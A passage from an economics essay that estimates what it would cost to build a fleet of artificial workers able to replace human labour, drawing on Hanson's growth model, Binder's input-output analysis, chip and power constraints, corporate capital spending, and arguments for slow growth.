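| Completed task (Zhu) | none | never | 2.0 times | $176 trillion |
| Computing hardware (Sytsma) | 15% | 51 months | 1.8 times | $81 trillion |
| Tokens, adjusted for quality (Zhu) | 52% | 11 months | 1.2 times | $5.5 trillion |
| Benchmark score two years old (Roodman and Bye) | 79% | 5.4 months | 0.6 times | $120 billion |
| Benchmark score, average (Roodman) | 92% | 3.2 months | 0.3 times | $1 billion |

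The rate in the bottom row is not believable, because five years of it would make a worker about 465,000 times cheaper. If the whole saving came from using less hardware, a 10-kilowatt worker would need 0.02 watts, a thousandth of what the human brain uses. Even the rate in the row above would bring it down to about 4 watts, less than the brain uses. Prices could fall at these rates for a while, but probably not until the fleet was complete.

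The middle row is already enough to refute the claim about the last portion, because $5.5 trillion is less than 5 per cent of one year's output. The top row does not contradict the claim, and it is the closest of the five to measuring what an employer pays for, which is finished work. But it covers only a short period, when buyers were moving to models that generate longer reasoning. That shift can keep offsetting falling token prices only if answers keep getting longer.

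### Chips, software and profit margins

According to Li's count for Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of arithmetic could run about 1.8 times as many agents. If arithmetic also became 15 per cent cheaper, the hardware to run an agent on a given model cost about half as much as a year earlier. That is close to Zhu's rate, but only by coincidence. Better software reduces the cost further by getting the same ability from a smaller model.

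Buyers can spend such a saving on building faster. Capacity that grows 4.6-fold a year doubles every 5.4 months instead of every nine. If the fleet kept up that pace and hardware prices halved every 11 months, each doubling would cost 1.4 times as much as the one before. The fleet would be complete two years sooner, but its last half would cost $21 trillion instead of $5.5 trillion, because buyers would purchase more of the chips early, before prices had fallen as far.

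Some of the fall in prices does not make a fleet cheaper to build. Roodman and Bye suggest that AI companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. When that premium disappears, employers pay less, but the fleet needs as many chips as before. Nils Lehr, commenting on their article, pointed out that AI companies make large losses, so investors may also be paying for part of the decline.

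### New abilities start out expensive

Prices have fallen fast only for abilities that some model already has, and the last portion of the fleet needs abilities that no model has yet.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* explains why new abilities tend to be expensive at first. Recent training methods have let models do harder tasks largely by making good use of longer outputs, and hard tasks often need more steps, which add to the cost of every run. The cost of a new ability then falls quickly, as it did for earlier ones.

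So the price starts falling from its level when a system can first do the job. Suppose the first system that could do everything used 400 kilowatts, the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range. A fleet of 860 million would cost 115 years of world output. Reducing that to one year of output would take just under two years at Roodman's average rate, six and a half years at Zhu's quality-adjusted rate, and 29 years if computing became only 15 per cent cheaper each year.

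It is therefore quite plausible that automating everything would become possible before it became affordable. The gap would probably last years rather than decades, unless software stopped improving once the system worked.

### A workforce that adds to output

Robin Hanson gave an early account of how an artificial workforce might pay for its own expansion. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* starts from a standard production function:

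**Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ**

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. Hanson changed the model so that labour includes machines as well as people. While computers are expensive, nobody builds machines to replace people, and wages rise with output. Once computers are cheap enough, investors build as many artificial workers as are profitable.

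Hanson set the exponents at 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for other capital and 0.02 for computers, and assumed that computer prices halve every two years. In his model the economy grows by 4.3 per cent a year without machine workers and by 45 per cent a year with them, which doubles it every 18 months. If people kept some jobs that only they could do, so that the exponent on human labour was 0.05 instead of zero, the doubling time would be 27 months.

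Nearly all of the extra growth comes from cheaper computers. If their price stopped falling, Hanson's formula would give growth of only about 4.3 per cent a year, even with machine workers. The formula's exponents add to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only 71 per cent, and growth slows in an economy that only adds more machines. In this model, growth can't pay for the fleet unless prices are also falling.

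Falling prices also give investors a reason to wait. In Hanson's model, a machine has to earn the interest on its price plus whatever its price loses that year. At 10 per cent interest and Zhu's quality-adjusted rate of price decline, a machine priced at $41,000 must earn $34,000 a year, or about $8,100 per full-time equivalent, which is half the average pay of a working person. If prices fell 13-fold a year, the same machine would have to earn $26,000 per full-time equivalent, and for most of the world's jobs an employer would do better to wait.

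### A worked example

A simple example separates the effect of growth from that of falling prices. Suppose that:

**output = $120 trillion × (labour ÷ 3.6 billion)^0.5**

Labour is the total number of human and artificial full-time equivalents, with each artificial worker counting as 4.2. Its exponent is one half, matching labour's share of world income. In this calculation, everyone keeps working, the stock of other machines and buildings stays the same and, for now, nothing wears out. The world spends a quarter of its output each year on the 10-kilowatt fleet, which costs $350 trillion at constant prices.

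In the first year, $30 trillion buys 8.6 per cent of the fleet. Labour rises by 8.6 per cent and output by 4.2 per cent, to $125 trillion. A quarter of that is $31.3 trillion, so the second year's purchase is slightly larger than the first.

| After | Fleet complete if output stays level | Output with the fleet's help | Fleet complete with its help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 17% | $130 trillion | 18% |
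| 4 years | 34% | $140 trillion | 36% |
| 6 years | 51% | $150 trillion | 57% |
| 8 years | 69% | $160 trillion | 79% |
| 10 years | 86% | $170 trillion | 100% |

The fleet takes 11.7 years to build if output stays level and 9.8 years if it grows. Growth saves little time because the new workers share the existing factories, shops and lorries. The economist Tom Cunningham, in his draft essay *Taking AGI Literally*, uses a labour share of two thirds and writes that doubling labour raises output by a third, but the production function he states gives 59 per cent. With the higher figure, the build would still take a little over nine years.

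Wear matters more than growth. If computing equipment lasts five years and buildings twenty, about 15 per cent of the fleet's value wears out each year. At some point the whole budget then goes on replacements:

| Price of a new worker | Build time if output stays level | Build time if output grows with the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, no wear | 11.7 years | 9.8 years |
| Constant, with wear | never (stops at 57%) | never (stops at 76%) |
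| Falls 15% a year, with wear | 8.6 years | 7.5 years |
| Halves every year, with wear | 3.7 years | 3.5 years |

If the world spent a quarter of its output on this fleet, it would never finish it at constant prices. If prices halved every year, it would finish in under four years, and growth would shorten that by only about two months.

Sytsma's model for RAND is more detailed and includes research done by AI. It compares an economy in which AI agents can replace workers with one in which AI is only a tool. Across many simulations from 2025 to 2045, the economy with agents grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average, with a median of 2.6. A few runs ended with output several orders of magnitude larger. The most important inputs were how many agents a unit of computing can run and how much of its output the economy invests in computing. The first input determines the hardware needed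 per worker, which is also the largest uncertainty in the cost of the fleet, so estimates of how much growth will help are as uncertain as estimates of the cost.

### An economy that builds its own workers

The worked example leaves out the strongest form of growth, because it holds factories and machines constant. If robots can build those too, the economy can expand its workforce, factories and machines together.

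*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast the economy could grow if robots and chips replaced human workers and the whole system used its output to make more of itself. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), used input-output analysis. His data came from US government tables for 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment and buildings each one holds.

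A simplified version of the calculation has only one industry. Suppose it has $150 of machines for every $100 of new machines it makes in a year, beyond those that replace worn-out ones. Because the new machines also start producing, the industry doubles in about a year. The full calculation does this for hundreds of industries at once and finds the mix that grows fastest.

Binder found that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. If it reinvested half its output and people consumed the rest, it would double every 20 months. Today's economy can't do this because it lacks the workers to staff extra factories. The estimate assumes no new technology beyond the automation.

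At that speed, growth would easily pay for the last portion. After three doublings of output, a $350 trillion fleet would cost about four months of output instead of 2.9 years. The economy could also start growing this fast before the whole fleet was built. It would first need machines that can mine, build and manufacture, and those could later produce the ones that wait at tables or look after patients.

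The result is less secure if artificial workers are expensive. The calculation behind it includes only about $3,300 of data centre hardware for each person replaced. It uses Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain but assumes that chips run at their advertised speed. At the speeds operators achieve in practice, hardware for the same brain estimate costs about $38,000 per full-time equivalent, slightly more than ten times as much. Binder reports that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly change the growth rate. But a 10-kilowatt worker costs about $98,000 per full-time equivalent, 30 times the $3,300 in the calculation.

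Fast growth also takes time to reach, because today's economy makes a lot of consumer goods and very few robots. In Binder's model of the transition, total production took several years to double. Electricity generation doubled in about four years and again in another two, and robot production reached tens of millions a year within a few years. Prices of physical goods rose at first, because investors outbid everyone else for machinery and builders. So early growth would make the fleet more expensive for a while, just when its owners were trying to expand it.

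### Chips, power and things that take time

Growth in AI chip production has already slowed. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Stewart and colleagues report that it grew roughly 6-fold in 2023. They also found some evidence of a further slowdown, but it was not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

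The world's stock of AI computing can't keep growing 3.3-fold a year if sales grow only 2.5-fold a year. Old chips make up a shrinking share of the stock, so it eventually grows at the same rate as sales.

Input-output tables are a poor guide to bottlenecks like the one in high-bandwidth memory. They show that chips are a small part of what an industrial economy has to make, but they don't show how long a memory maker needs to equip a new factory, which can delay supply even if spending on the industry rises tenfold.

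Shortages also interrupt the fall in prices. Epoch AI expects a "compute crunch" if demand for tokens keeps outgrowing supply, especially for agents that work with long texts. Users willing to pay more would bid up the price of the best models, while everyday users moved to smaller ones. The best artificial workers, which the hardest jobs need, could then become more expensive even as the price of a fixed level of ability kept falling.

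A shortage of power could delay the fleet longer than a shortage of chips. Van Nieuwerburgh considers access to reliable power, transmission lines and suitable sites as important to AI's expansion as better models and chips. At 10 kilowatts per worker, the fleet would need 2.4 times as much electricity as the world now generates. Even if the whole world kept to the schedule in Binder's transition model, which is based on American data, building that much extra capacity would take nearly six years. Better software would help, because a worker that needs fewer chips also needs less electricity.

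Oil is the only natural resource Binder expects to run short, after the economy has grown severalfold. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs would make the economy's doubling time closer to two years than one. Metals matter less, because mining is only about 1 per cent of output and could become much more expensive without slowing the rest of the economy much.

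Demand could stop the expansion earlier, because owners would not build another hundred million workers without customers for what those workers produce. Demand for physical goods is far from its limit. Binder estimates that bringing everyone to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Demand for office work may be closer to its limit, since much of that work exists to serve an economy of the present size.

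### What companies are spending now

Van Nieuwerburgh expects the United States to complete 183 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2032. Completing them, along with early spending on another 118 gigawatts, would cost about $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63 per cent of US GDP a year. That is a larger share of GDP than the country spent on its canal, railway, electrification, highway or telecommunications booms.

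At one kilowatt each, 183 gigawatts would still run only 183 million artificial workers, about a fifth of the fleet of 860 million. At 10 kilowatts each, it would run 18 million, or 2 per cent. The spending averages $1.3 trillion a year, about 1 per cent of world output. The $30 trillion a year assumed in the worked example is 23 times as much and nearly equal to the output of the United States.

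Spending has been rising quickly towards that level. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, added up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, some of which goes on things other than AI:

| Year | Capital spending of the five companies | Compared with US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
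| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

The 2026 forecast is nearly twice the 2025 figure, and the 2027 estimate is 44 per cent above 2026. If spending kept growing at 44 per cent a year, it would reach $30 trillion in 2036. The companies can't keep financing it from their own earnings, because in 2026 their capital spending will exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time, according to Van Nieuwerburgh. They increasingly rely on leases, loans and outside investors, who will want to see revenue from the first hundred million workers before they pay for the next hundred million.

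Wachter and Wachter inferred from the spending how much growth the companies must be expecting. AI-sector productivity has to rise about 2.7-fold to justify the investment planned for 2027. That rise would add 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030, and two more jumps of the same size could bring the addition to as much as 58 points. Even then, a fleet that costs 2.9 years of today's output would cost 1.8 years of the larger output. These figures reflect investors' expectations, and investors have been badly wrong about new technologies before.

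### The case for slow growth

Most economists expect much less growth than this. Wachter and Wachter cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by only about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. Cunningham discusses a survey in which experts considered a "rapid" scenario, with AI better than people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. They expected it to add only about 1.5 per cent to GDP growth over 2025 to 2050, compared with slow AI progress.

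History supports those who doubt that growth will speed up sharply. Hanson's projection from past growth gave a median date of around 2025 for the world economy to start doubling every year or two, and it has not done so. Electricity, computers and the internet all spread without causing such a jump.

Cunningham finds the usual reasons for slow growth unconvincing if machines can do everything. New technology may take decades to spread, but he calculates that this hardly matters if potential output doubles every year. After five years, potential output would be 32 times the starting level, and closing just 3.5 per cent of the gap between actual and potential output in a year would more than double actual output. His argument depends on that doubling, though. In the worked example, where factories and machines stay the same, potential output rises by only 41 per cent in ten years. With a 20-year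 lag, most of that increase would arrive too late to help pay for the fleet.

A better objection is that some essential work has to stay with people. Binder replies that people freed from other jobs could do it. That is persuasive for tasks most people can learn, but much less so for a specialist trade with a ten-year apprenticeship, or for anything that simply takes time, like a drug trial or a planning inquiry.

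Regulation could also slow construction. Binder thinks regulation could not stop it for long, because an automated economy could grow up almost anywhere and any country that allowed one would soon be much richer. That may be true of factories, but a country that welcomed robots would still need chips, and very few companies can make the most advanced ones. Governments that wanted to slow the expansion could start with those companies.

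Slow growth weakens only one of the two replies, because the price of an artificial worker can keep falling in an economy that hardly grows. Slow growth would be decisive only if progress in chips and software also stalled. If it did, and world output grew by 4.5 per cent a year (the usual 3 per cent plus 1.5 per cent from AI), the cost of the 10-kilowatt fleet would take about 25 years to fall from 2.9 years of world output to one.
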